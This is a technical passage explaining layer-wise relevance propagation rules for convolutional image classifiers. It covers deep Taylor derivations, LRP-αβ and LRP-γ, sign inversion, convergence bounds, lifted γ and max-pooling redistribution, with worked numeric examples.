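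On VGG-16, both settings scored 0.431 on Gibaru and Nyiri's measure of faithfulness, and the pure rule scored 0.053. To compute the measure, they blurred patches of each image from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then took the difference between the areas under the two score curves. Since the two settings are equally faithful by this measure, the reason to use α = 2, β = 1 on such a network is that it shows opposing evidence, which the positive-only rule can't do.

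### Deriving the positive-only rule

So far, the only justification for distributing relevance according to positive contributions alone is that it gives tidy pictures. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) set out to replace such heuristics with a derivation.

Their starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point x̃ using its derivatives there:

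f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) is zero, the terms of the sum account for the whole score, and each can serve as the relevance of one input. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. Searching for such an image is slow and may fail when the function is a deep network, so deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately, which is much easier.

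The derivation for one ReLU neuron goes as follows.

1. Assume that the neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, R_j = c_j a_j. Then R_j = c_j max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j), which is itself a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights.
2. Look for a root point among non-negative activations, since the layer below has ReLUs and can't output anything else. Keep the inputs with negative weights as they are, and shrink those with positive weights by a common fraction t until the neuron's sum reaches zero.
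3. Write P for the positive pool, without the bias. Shrinking lowers the sum from z_j to z_j − tP, so it reaches zero at t = z_j / P.
4. The Taylor term of an input with a positive weight is the derivative c_j w_ij times the change t a_i. This equals c_j z_ij z_j / P, and because c_j z_j = R_j, it is (z_ij / P) R_j. The other inputs have not moved, so their terms are zero.

These are the shares of the positive-only rule. For the example neuron, t is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, and the root point has activations of 1.4625, 0.4875 and 1.3. With R_j = 1 and a_j = 0.1, c_j is 10. The first input's term is 10 × 2 × 0.0375 = 0.75, and the second's is 10 × 2 × 0.0125 = 0.25.

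Step 2 requires a bias of zero or below. A neuron with a large positive bias can stay active even when all its positive inputs are at zero, and then the search finds no root. Montavon, Samek and Müller therefore advise training networks with zero or negative biases, but someone explaining an already trained network has to work with its existing biases.

To repeat the argument one layer down, the relevance of each lower neuron must again be its activation times a positive constant. It does factor into a_i c_i, with

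c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ (a_j / P_j) c_j

but c_i isn't constant, because a_j and P_j both depend on a_i. Montavon, Samek and Müller argue that it is approximately constant because two nested sums dilute the dependence. That seems fair for neurons with little cancellation and doubtful for the rest. If the example neuron's third activation is 0.5, raising the first activation from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the first input's factor by about 3%. If the third activation is 1.3, the same change takes the factor from 0.5 to 1.43, nearly three times as much. A lower neuron that feeds hundreds of others averages over such cases, which helps, but how much it helps depends on the network.

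The derivation also starts from a function that is never negative, so it covers only positive logits. It yields only α = 1, β = 0, and the settings that allow negative relevance are left without a derivation.

### The objection about root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory doesn't justify the trust people have placed in it. Earlier work had found that some of these heatmaps stay the same even when the last layer's weights are random, and Sixt and Landgraf looked for the cause in the theory.

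Sixt and Landgraf first object that root points can lie outside the region where the expansion is valid. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region, so that the same neurons stay active between them. These regions can be tiny in deep networks, and the fast closed-form rules include no check for this condition. In experiments on a small fully connected network, Sixt and Landgraf found a substantial number of inputs whose root points lay outside the valid region.

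Sixt and Landgraf also show that the theory leaves the user too much freedom. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition amounts to gradient × input, which it was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as in step 2 above, the derivative of a layer's relevance also depends on how they move. The user controls that movement, and a suitable choice can provably justify any explanation.

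The example neuron shows a milder form of this freedom. All three root points below have non-negative activations and lie on the border where the neuron switches off.

| How the search moves | Root point | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the inputs with positive weights | 1.4625, 0.4875, 1.3 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Shrink all inputs together | 0, 0, 0 | 30, 10, −39 |
| Take the shortest route to the border | 1.488, 0.488, 1.318 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.53 |

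The positive-only rule comes from the decision to leave the opposing inputs unchanged, which is made to keep the shares non-negative. Restricting the search to non-negative activations does not single out this rule, because shrinking all the inputs gives the pure rule and taking the shortest route gives the w² rule, which LRP users normally reserve for the first layer.

Samek and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, answer part of the objection well by placing the root point just on the active side of the border, where the neuron's sum is positive but vanishingly small. The neuron is linear between that point and the actual input, so its expansion is valid and the shares are exact. But each neuron in a layer has its own root point, and moving the inputs to reach one neuron's root would switch other neurons on or off, so the finished heatmap has no single reference image. The derivation therefore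 justifies how one neuron's relevance is split, but it doesn't prove that the heatmap is a Taylor expansion of the network.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues conceded something similar about this freedom in 2015. They called a heatmap consistent if it conserves the score and contains no negative values, but pointed out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would also be consistent. They concluded that nobody can list every property a good heatmap needs, and that the rest have to come from the choice of algorithm. That is reasonable, but it means the positive-only rule has to be judged by how it behaves.

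The positive-only rule tends to avoid abrupt changes in relevance when the inputs change slightly, which is a clear advantage whether or not the Taylor argument holds. Montavon, Samek and Müller build a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive inputs. For inputs 2.01 and 2, gradient × input assigns 2.01 to the first and 0 to the second. If the inputs swap values, so do the relevances, although the output hasn't changed. The positive-only rule gives about 1.01 and 1.00 before the swap and 1.00 and 1.01 after it. Gibaru and Nyiri prove under mild conditions that the rule stays continuous when an isolated ReLU switches, whereas the pure rule can jump. This fits the noise figures for VGG-16 above.

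### Backward attribution as a game

The positive-only rule can also be read as a random walk. The walk starts at the class output and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each lower neuron with a probability equal to its share. From the example neuron, it goes to input 1 three times out of four, to input 2 otherwise, and never to input 3. A pixel's relevance is the logit times the probability that the walk ends there, apart from what biases absorb. Excitation backpropagation, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2016, uses this rule. Samek and colleagues note that its formula is identical to LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, because it assumes non-negative activations. Software and test results for one method therefore apply to the other, as long as the rest of the network is treated the same way.

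A random walk can't produce negative relevance, because probabilities are never negative. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues solve this with a game in which two opposing players move a token backward through the network. At an active neuron, the token enters the positive or the negative pool with equal probability. If it enters the negative pool, the turn passes to the other player. The player whose turn it is then picks a lower neuron from the pool.

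The payoff for picking a neuron is the logarithm of its contribution, plus a bonus for keeping the choice random, scaled by a temperature τ. The best strategy picks each neuron with a probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the contributions, as in LRP-αβ. The parameters α and β weight the positive and negative pools. A pixel's relevance is the logit times the difference between the weighted play that reaches it on one player's turn and on the other's. A path counts in favour of the class if it passes through an even number of negative contributions, and against it if the number is odd.

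Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of LRP-αβ in a ReLU network, including those that deep Taylor decomposition could not derive. The proof does not show which α and β to use. They say that the network's architecture doesn't determine a single game, and that other games may give other insights.

The more practical result is a new temperature parameter, τ. In the example neuron's positive pool, lowering τ to 0.5 changes the split from 75:25 to 90:10, and raising it to 2 makes it about 63:37. A low temperature sends relevance along the strongest paths and sharpens the heatmap without adding any blue. Zimmermann and colleagues also let players avoid neurons whose values are sensitive to input noise. On VGG-16, a variant tuned for localisation placed 68.5% of its positive relevance on the labelled object, compared with 61.3% for LRP-ε, the best established method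 in that test. On ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, such a variant placed 71.9% there, compared with 71.1% for the runner-up, LRP-γ.

The same runner-up rules did better when the test was to remove pixels and measure the change in the score. So the sharper maps match human outlines of the object more closely but show less of what the network used. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that sharper routing can drop evidence outside the object that affected the prediction. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on the background needs that evidence, so a temperature tuned for localisation would be a bad choice.

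### Choosing a reference flow

Gibaru and Nyiri reach the same rules through a minimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections and allow only flows that start with the logit and conserve relevance at every hidden neuron. The user supplies a reference, a number for every connection read off the forward pass. The problem is to find the allowed flow whose split at each neuron is closest to the reference's. Relative entropy measures the distance between the two splits and is zero only if their proportions match.

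The solution is unique. If ρ_ij is the reference value for the connection from i to j, each message is

m_ij = (ρ_ij / Σ_k ρ_kj) R_j

Different references give different rules:

| Reference for the connection from i to j | Rule |
|---|---|
| z_ij | LRP-0 |
| z_ij⁺ | LRP-z+ |
| α z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ | LRP-αβ |

This is a limited justification. The minimum distance is always zero, so the flow copies the reference's proportions, and any rule that splits relevance in fixed proportions could be written this way. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem neither determines which reference to use nor guarantees a faithful heatmap. It is useful for showing that the rules differ only in their reference.

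The framework also makes it easy to invent rules. One of Gibaru and Nyiri's inventions gives the positive pool a fraction of the relevance equal to the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and gives the rest to the negative pool, also as positive relevance. If the example neuron were half as active as the strongest neuron in its layer, the shares would be 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the input that nearly switched the neuron off would get the most credit for its activity. Even so, this rule scored 0.419 on their patch-blurring test on VGG-16, almost level with the positive-only rule's 0.431, and it scored highest of the rules they tried on ConvNeXt-Tiny. A good score on this kind of test evidently doesn't show that a rule treats opposing inputs sensibly.

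Another variant compares the flow with the reference connection by connection instead of comparing splits. It needs an iterative solver, takes 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16, and scored 0.329, so there is little reason to use it on a network like VGG-16.

### Starting from a negative logit

All the examples so far start from positive relevance. If LRP-αβ starts from a negative logit, the heatmap's signs are wrong. Suppose an output neuron has contributions of 3, 1 and −6, so its logit is −2.

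| Contribution | LRP-0 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −6 | −6 | 0 | 2 |

The pure rule returns the contributions because its denominator is also negative, which cancels the logit's minus sign. The pools in LRP-αβ are always positive, so the minus sign remains. With α = 2 and β = 1, each input's relevance has the opposite sign to its contribution. The positive-only rule marks the two supporting inputs as evidence against the class and assigns zero relevance to the input that made the logit negative. Gibaru and Nyiri state the general result that every relevance has the sign of the output if the reference has no negative values.

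This can happen when explaining a class that the network did not predict, the single output of a two-class network, or a negative regression output. In a softmax classifier, the sign of a logit may not mean anything, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but would turn the logit of −2 into 8 and the blue heatmap red. Software that divides a heatmap by its sum hides the problem by making a wholly negative map positive, but printing the logit next to the heatmap reveals it.

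The simplest remedy is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε for the output layer, which is a good choice there anyway. The three neurons below then receive relevances of 3, 1 and −6, and LRP-αβ can be used for the layers below them. Another option, if someone wants to know what counted against a class, is to explain the negated logit. Its contributions are −3, −1 and 6, so the positive-only rule assigns the whole score of 2 to the third input.

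Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, instead start the positive-only rule from the sum of the positive contributions to the logit. That sum is 4 in this example, so the shares are 3, 1 and 0. The starting value can't be negative, and the heatmap adds up to the support for the class rather than to its logit. They train classifiers to ignore the background by penalising relevance there, and they propagate from all the classes at once. If starting values could be negative, negative relevance from one class could cancel positive relevance from another and hide the network's use of the background. Since the positive-only map misses evidence against a class, they also penalise an LRP-ε map.

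This inversion can't occur in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because neurons with negative sums hold no relevance. It can occur with activation functions that let negative values through. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used α = 1, β = 0 for agents playing video games, where all inputs and activations were non-negative. For a biomechanical model with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, it used α = 2, β = 1. This lets negative contributions receive relevance, but it doesn't prevent inversion. A neuron whose contributions are all negative passes on nothing under the positive-only rule, and under α = 2, β = 1 it passes on its relevance with the sign reversed. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also lets negative values through, the positive-only rule lost 45% of the logit in the median image at points where both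 contributions to a sum were negative. Gibaru and Nyiri's remedy for empty pools restored conservation there.

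## Convolution layers with rectifiers: enlarging positive contributions

LRP-αβ uses the same α and β for every neuron, so a neuron's only negative contribution gets the same share whether it is −0.001 or −3.9. LRP-γ avoids this. It keeps all the contributions in one sum and enlarges the positive ones before splitting:

m_ij = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z_kj⁺) × R_j

This rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. When γ = 0, it is the same as the pure rule, and as γ grows, it approaches the positive-only rule.

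| γ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum of absolute shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure rule) | 30 | 10 | −39 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 3.41 | 1.14 | −3.55 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.49 | −0.95 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.757 | 0.252 | −0.010 | 1.02 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the change happens below γ = 1. At γ = 100, the rule is the positive-only rule with a trace of blue.

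The negative share also depends on the size of the negative contribution. If the third activation falls from 1.3 to 0.5, the third input's share at γ = 0.25 shrinks from −3.55 to −0.43. The problem doesn't arise when a neuron has no negative contributions, because the formula then splits R_j in proportion to the contributions.

### How γ tames cancellation

P_j is the sum of neuron j's positive contributions, and N_j is the total size of its negative ones. The denominator is z_j + γP_j, so γP_j plays the same role as ε in the stabilised rule. Compared with the pure rule, every message shrinks by a factor of z_j / (z_j + γP_j), and the positive messages then grow by a factor of 1 + γ, which restores conservation.

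Because P_j grows in proportion to the weights, a given γ has the same effect whatever the scale of the layer, unlike a fixed ε.

In a ReLU network, a neuron that holds relevance has a positive sum, so N_j is smaller than P_j and the total negative share is less than R_j / γ. The absolute values of the shares therefore add up to less than (1 + 2/γ) R_j. This limit is 9 R_j for γ = 0.25, 3 R_j for γ = 1 and 1.02 R_j for γ = 100.

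The rule also removes the jump that occurs under the pure rule when a neuron switches off. Suppose again that the example neuron feeds its logit with a weight of 10. As the third activation rises from 1.3 to 1.32, 1.33 and 1.34, the first input's share at γ = 0.25 falls from 3.41 to 1.44, 0.37 and 0.

Biases receive an intermediate share of the relevance. If the example neuron has a bias of 0.4 and the code enlarges it like any other positive contribution, it receives 31% of the relevance at γ = 0.25, compared with 80% under the pure rule and 9% under the positive-only rule.

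### Enlarging weights or contributions

Many implementations enlarge the positive weights, replacing w_ij with w_ij + γ max(0, w_ij). This fits the four-step computation because it only needs a copy of the layer with altered weights. When all activations are zero or positive, only positive weights can make positive contributions, so enlarging the positive weights is equivalent to enlarging the positive contributions.

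Enlarging positive contributions and enlarging positive weights give different results once activations can be negative. If a neuron has activations of 1.5, −0.5 and −1.3 and weights of 2, −2 and 3, its contributions are 3, 1 and −3.9. These match the example neuron, so enlarging the positive contributions with γ = 1 gives the same shares of 1.46, 0.49 and −0.95. Enlarging the positive weights instead changes the contributions to 6, 1 and −7.8, because the third input has a positive weight and a negative activation. The total is then −0.8, and the shares are −7.5, −1.25 and 9.75, which still sum to 1 but all have the wrong sign.

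So the weight version is safe in the interior layers of a ReLU network but unsafe after any activation function that lets negative values through. The contribution version takes a little more computation, because it has to apply positive weights to positive activations and negative weights to negative activations.

### Neurons with negative sums

Activation functions that let negative values through create a second difficulty, which also affects the contribution version. A neuron with a negative sum can now hold relevance. For example, a neuron could have contributions of 3, 1 and −6, which sum to −2, and a relevance of 1.

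| γ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | −3.75 | −1.25 | 6 |
| 0.45 | −21.75 | −7.25 | 30 |
| 0.5 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.25 | −0.015 |

Here a small γ makes the shares larger. The denominator P_j + γP_j − N_j is zero when γ equals N_j / P_j − 1, which is 0.5 in this case. Above that value the shares are moderate again, but their signs have flipped, as they do when LRP-αβ starts from a negative logit. The pure rule gives the sensible signs, because the neuron's negative output counted in favour of the class and the input that pushed it down should therefore receive the positive share.

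One could avoid both problems by enlarging whichever contributions have the same sign as the neuron's sum. With γ = 0.25, the shares would then be −0.86, −0.29 and 2.14.

### LRP as a product of matrices

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, ask how large relevance values can get after many layers. They start from an analogy with the gradient. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of Jacobian matrices, one per layer, whose entries are the derivatives of the upper neurons with respect to the lower ones. LRP likewise computes the heatmap by multiplying one matrix M per layer, from the output down, but the entry for lower neuron i and upper neuron j is the fraction of j's relevance R_j that goes to i.

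For the example neuron, the Jacobian's column is its weights, (2, 2, −3). Under the positive-only rule, the column of M is (0.75, 0.25, 0). If we double the weights, the Jacobian's column doubles and the column of M doesn't change. Conservation means that each column of M sums to 1.

This explains why LRP-αβ is insensitive to the size of the weights. A gradient's upper bound is a product of the layers' weight norms, so doubling the weights of three layers multiplies the bound by eight. In the fractions in M, the overall scale of the weights cancels. Binder and colleagues think this also explains why LRP heatmaps change little in tests that replace trained weights with random ones.

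The paper's first bound uses singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. It includes a factor of √R for every layer, where R is the number of neurons in the layer's output. One convolution layer with 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 contributes a factor of about 317, so the bound is nearly useless in a deep network. The paper therefore derives a second bound by tracking the total positive and total negative relevance through the layers.

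### Bounds for three layers

Suppose the backward pass starts from a relevance of 1. Define the spread as the gap between the highest and the lowest value that any one pixel's relevance can take. For LRP-αβ with n layers, the second bound limits the spread to

2^(n−1) (1 + 2β)(1 + β)^(n−1) if β > 0, and 1 if β = 0

With three layers and β = 1, this is 4 × 3 × 4 = 48. The total positive relevance is at most 32, and the total negative relevance is at least −16. With β = 0, every relevance lies between 0 and 1.

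For LRP-γ, let b be (1 + γ) / (1 + γ − √γ), which holds for γ of 4 or more. The bound is

2^(n−1) b^(n−1) (b + 1 / (√γ − 1))

With γ = 100, b is 101/91, or about 1.11. Three layers give 4 × 1.23 × 1.22, about 6.0.

These limits are looser than necessary. With β = 1, the absolute relevances can at most triple at each layer, so the spread after three layers is at most 27. Under the condition on γ that the bound assumes, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1.8 for γ = 100. The factor of 2 per layer comes from the proof. As γ goes to infinity, the three-layer bound tends to 4, although the rule tends to the positive-only rule, whose spread is 1.

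For a network of 50 layers, the published bound for β = 1 is about 10³⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. The positive-only bound stays at 1 for any depth and is the only one of the three that is of much use for deep networks.

### The condition γ must meet

The bound for LRP-γ holds only if γ is greater than 1 and, for every neuron with some positive contributions,

N_j / P_j < √γ

The condition keeps the denominator well away from zero. With γ = 100, the negative contributions can total up to ten times the positive ones. For the neuron with contributions 3, 1 and −6, the negative total is 1.5 times the positive total, so γ must be above 2.25.

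In a ReLU network without biases, N_j / P_j is below 1 for every neuron that holds relevance, so any γ above 1 satisfies the condition where it matters. The condition restricts γ further when the network has large positive biases and the code ignores them in the backward pass, or when neurons with negative sums can hold relevance. The theorem does not cover the common setting γ = 0.25, but in a ReLU network the limit of 9 per layer derived above still applies to it.

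### The convergence experiment

Binder and colleagues wanted the bounds so they could study averages of heatmaps. Researchers in medical imaging often run a network on several altered copies of one image, for instance with shifted colours, and average the results. To reduce noise, SmoothGrad similarly averages gradients over copies with added random noise, and SmoothLRP does the same with LRP.

For both gradients and LRP, the error of such an average falls with the square root of the number of copies. The error is also proportional to the spread, so the number of copies needed grows with the square of the spread. To bring one pixel's average within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability, the three-layer bounds require about 185 copies for β = 0, 6,700 for γ = 100 and 425,000 for β = 1. Even an error of 0.1 is far too large to be useful, since the average pixel of a 224 × 224 image holds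 about 1/50,000 of the relevance. The theory is therefore useful for ranking the rules but not for choosing how many copies to run.

The experiment therefore measured convergence directly. It used the first 1,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The pretrained models were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the newer EfficientNet-V2-S, and one transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny, which processes an image as patches that exchange information. For each image, Binder and colleagues made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies, either by adding Gaussian noise or by changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They averaged the heatmaps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages, which is small if a method converges quickly.

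The table gives the median distance for gradient × input divided by the median distance for each LRP rule, with 50 noisy copies. A ratio above 1 favours LRP. The figure before each arrow compares the raw averages, and the figure after it compares the averages scaled to the same length.

| Rule | EfficientNet-V2-S | ResNet-50 | Swin-V2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1,461 → 7.7 | 338 → 6.8 | 11,557 → 7.4 |
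| α = 2, β = 1 | 447 → 3.0 | 52 → 2.9 | 1,575 → 3.2 |
| γ = 1,000 | 1,363 → 7.7 | 322 → 6.6 | 821 → 0.7 |
| γ = 100 | 904 → 7.6 | 281 → 6.3 | 533 → 0.6 |

The huge advantage in the raw averages mostly disappears after normalisation, because most of it was a difference in units. LRP's values here sum to 1, while gradients can have any size. Dividing every gradient map by 1,000 would make its averages appear to converge 1,000 times faster without making them more informative. The normalised ratios are the ones that matter in practice, since people look at the pattern of a heatmap. A ratio of 3 is still useful, because it means very roughly a ninth as many copies are needed. But the bounds cover only the raw averages, so they don't explain the advantage that remains.

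Colour changes gave smaller normalised ratios than noise. Again with 50 copies, the ratios ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 for the positive-only rule and from 0.9 to 1.3 for α = 2, β = 1. On Swin-V2-Tiny, LRP-γ did worse than gradient × input under both kinds of change. Binder and colleagues say they never checked whether γ met the condition in these networks, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem for LRP-γ.

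Some numbers changed in the version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that Binder and colleagues presented in June 2026 in the Findings track of CVPR, a computer vision conference. In that version's supplement, the normalised ratio for γ = 1,000 on EfficientNet-V2-S fell from 7.7 to 0.7, and the raw ratio fell from 1,363 to 0.6. Binder and colleagues don't explain the changes in the supplement. The normalised ratios for LRP-αβ under noise barely changed, but those under colour changes rose to between 5.3 and 6.8 for the positive-only rule and between 2.8 and 4.3 for α = 2, β = 1.

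The choice of baseline also matters. Compared with the squared gradient, the rule with α = 2, β = 1 had normalised ratios under noise of 1.1 to 1.8 in the 2025 version and 0.5 to 0.8 in the 2026 version. Only the positive-only rule beat both gradient baselines on every network in both versions. This result concerns only stability, and a method that coloured every image the same way would converge at once without explaining anything.

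### Faithfulness at extreme settings

The 2026 supplement also tests whether the heatmaps identify the right regions. It removes regions from each image, most relevant first, and tracks the network's score, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. A faithful heatmap makes the score fall quickly. On all three networks, faithfulness drops when β is too high or γ is too low.

A large γ can still be too low. For a photograph of a tricycle and the network Swin-V2-Tiny, the supplement gives γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. But in the ReLU example neuron, γ = 10 was enough to remove nearly all the negative relevance.

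### Lifted γ

A single large γ protects the few neurons with extreme cancellation by suppressing negative relevance everywhere else. The supplement's lifted γ sets the value separately for each neuron:

γ_j = max(γ, (N_j / P_j)²)

The user's γ becomes a minimum, and a neuron gets a larger γ only if it needs one to reach the limit in the theorem's condition. The code computes both sums during the forward pass, so users don't have to tune each layer. The table applies a minimum of 0.25 to three versions of the example neuron, each with a relevance of 1.

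| Contributions | Shares with γ = 0.25 | γ_j | Shares with lifted γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1.5 | 1.07, 0.36, −0.43 | 0.25 | 1.07, 0.36, −0.43 |
| 3, 1, −3.9 | 3.41, 1.14, −3.55 | 0.95 | 1.50, 0.50, −1.00 |
| 3, 1, −6 | −3.75, −1.25, 6 | 2.25 | 1.39, 0.46, −0.86 |

The first neuron has little cancellation, and lifting doesn't change its shares. The second neuron's contributions cancel almost completely, and it gets practically the same shares as under α = 2, β = 1. This is also the worst case, because with lifted γ the total negative share never exceeds the neuron's relevance, as long as the neuron has some positive contributions. In the third row, lifting makes the shares moderate but flips their signs compared with the pure rule, so it stabilises neurons with negative sums without solving the inversion.

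Lifting helped most where ordinary γ had failed, as measured by the normalised convergence ratios against gradient × input in the 2026 supplement, with 50 noisy copies.

| Rule | EfficientNet-V2-S | ResNet-50 | Swin-V2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 100 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Lifted, minimum 100 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

On ResNet-50, the lifted rule and the positive-only rule have the same ratio. This makes sense because a minimum of 100 leaves almost no negative relevance to distinguish them.

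Lifting also did better on a second faithfulness measure, on which higher scores are better. On EfficientNet-V2-S, γ = 5 scored 0.003, γ = 100 scored 0.006 and lifted γ with a minimum of 5 scored 0.01. On Swin-V2-Tiny, the corresponding scores were below zero, 0.03 and 0.04. The differences are statistically clear, but all the scores are close to zero, and according to the supplement, this measure gives extra weight to regions with little relevance. Such scores may also be uninformative for transformers. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that a related measure, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it was defined, because the outputs of many modern networks barely change when part of an image is masked.

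### Why recommended values differ so widely

For VGG-16, γ = 0.25 is a common choice, and Montavon's tutorial uses it in the lower convolution layers. Binder and colleagues tested γ values of 100 and 1,000. Nishankar and colleagues adapt LRP to transformers that merge neighbouring patches in their deeper layers. For the merging step, they use the positive-only rule, which amounts to an infinite γ.

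The activation function probably explains much of this range. The scale of the weights can't, because it cancels. VGG-16 uses ReLUs throughout, so the denominator stays away from zero for any positive γ. EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny use smooth activation functions that can output small negative values, and all three networks that Binder and colleagues tested, including ResNet-50, have layers whose sums go into an addition without an activation function in between. In such layers γ = 0.25 is a particularly bad value. A neuron that adds up thousands of contributions of both signs will often have positive and negative totals of similar size, and with γ = 0.25 the denominator is zero when the negative total is 1.25 times the size of the positive one. A γ of 100 raises that ratio to 101, which few neurons should reach.

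This is an inference from the formula, and it is incomplete. For γ = 10 to fail on Swin-V2-Tiny in this way, some neurons would need negative contributions about eleven times as large as their positive ones, which is plausible if a few activations are very large. Varying γ on VGG-16 and on a copy retrained with a smooth activation function would be a good test.

A growth factor that is harmless over a few layers can do serious damage over 50, so a value tuned for part of a network may fail when applied to the whole.

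The right γ also depends on the researcher's goal. A high value makes averages settle faster, but finding evidence against a class requires a low one. Automated searches still require someone to choose what to optimise, and different criteria may favour different values of γ. *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes LRP's settings with an evolutionary algorithm that scores heatmaps on faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) evaluates heatmaps on faithfulness, complexity, robustness, localisation and their response to randomised logits.

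For a new network, measuring N_j / P_j on a few dozen images is a better starting point than copying a published γ, and it takes little more than a forward pass. If the ratio is below 1 for nearly every neuron that holds relevance, a small γ is safe and keeps some of the negative evidence. If many ratios are above 1, a small fixed γ will produce erratic heatmaps, so it is safer to use the lifted version or a γ above the square of the largest ratio that occurs often.

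## Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

A convolutional network also has layers that pick the largest of several activations, rescale a feature map or add two feature maps. The propagation rules chosen for them can change the size and sign of the relevance shares that reach the convolutions below, though papers often cover these layers in a sentence or two.

### Max pooling

Suppose a 2 × 2 max-pooling window holds activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and its output of 4 has a relevance of 8. All three rules in the table conserve relevance.

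| Rule | Activation 4 | Activation 2 | Activation 1 | Activation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional to activation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Winner-takes-all gives the sharpest heatmap and puts the relevance where the response was strongest. VGG-16 has five pooling layers that each halve the width and height, so one position above the last pooling layer corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Without the convolutions in between, winner-takes-all would send that position's relevance to a single pixel, and equal sharing would spread it over all 1,024. The convolutions blur the single pixel and restore some detail within the block, but equal sharing still gives a coarser map. Proportional sharing gives a lower peak in the same place as winner-takes-all.

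Equal shares also give relevance to silent neurons, which is a worse problem than blur. If the window holds 4, 0, 0 and 0 and receives a relevance of 8, each of the three silent neurons gets 2. A silent ReLU neuron usually has a negative weighted sum. If its contributions are 3, 1 and −6, the pure rule passes on −3, −1 and 6, which credits the input that silenced the neuron. Proportional sharing avoids this because it gives silent neurons nothing, but it needs activations that are never negative. For activations of 4, −3, 1 and −1, the sum is only 1, so the same relevance of 8 is split into shares of 32, −24, 8 and −8. Winner-takes-all is safer if the network pools before the ReLU or uses an activation function that can output negative values.

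Winner-takes-all needs a rule for ties, which are common in flat parts of an image, such as a clear sky, where neighbouring neurons in a feature map apply the same filter to the same values. Always picking the first tied neuron shifts relevance towards one corner of each window. Dividing the relevance equally among the tied neurons avoids this shift, and proportional sharing divides it equally automatically.

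Near-ties are a bigger problem for winner-takes-all redistribution. If the object moves slightly and two activations of 4 and 3.99 swap values, winner-takes-all moves all the relevance from one neuron to the other, while the shares under proportional redistribution hardly change.

Pooling windows can also overlap. CaffeNet and ResNet-50 use 3 × 3 windows that move two positions at a time, so a neuron can belong to one, two or four windows. It sums the relevance it receives from each, as it would in a convolution layer. In one dimension, the activations 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1 form two overlapping windows of three, and both windows output 4. If these outputs have relevances of 8 and 6, winner-takes-all gives the middle neuron 14, while proportional sharing gives it 7.6 and its neighbours the rest. In flat regions, proportional and equal sharing both produce a faint grid, because a neuron in four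 windows receives four times as much relevance as a neuron in one.

Only winner-takes-all preserves the equality between the pure rule and gradient × input. In the example, an output of 4 with relevance 8 has a gradient of 2. The winner receives all of that gradient, so gradient × input is 4 × 2 = 8 for the winner and zero elsewhere. The other two rules give relevance to neurons whose gradient is zero, so even correct code for them would fail a test against gradient × input. According to *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, in the documentation for the LRP library Zennit, the ordinary gradient of max pooling already does what LRP intends, so the library does not change it.

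### Why the deep Taylor authors prefer sharing

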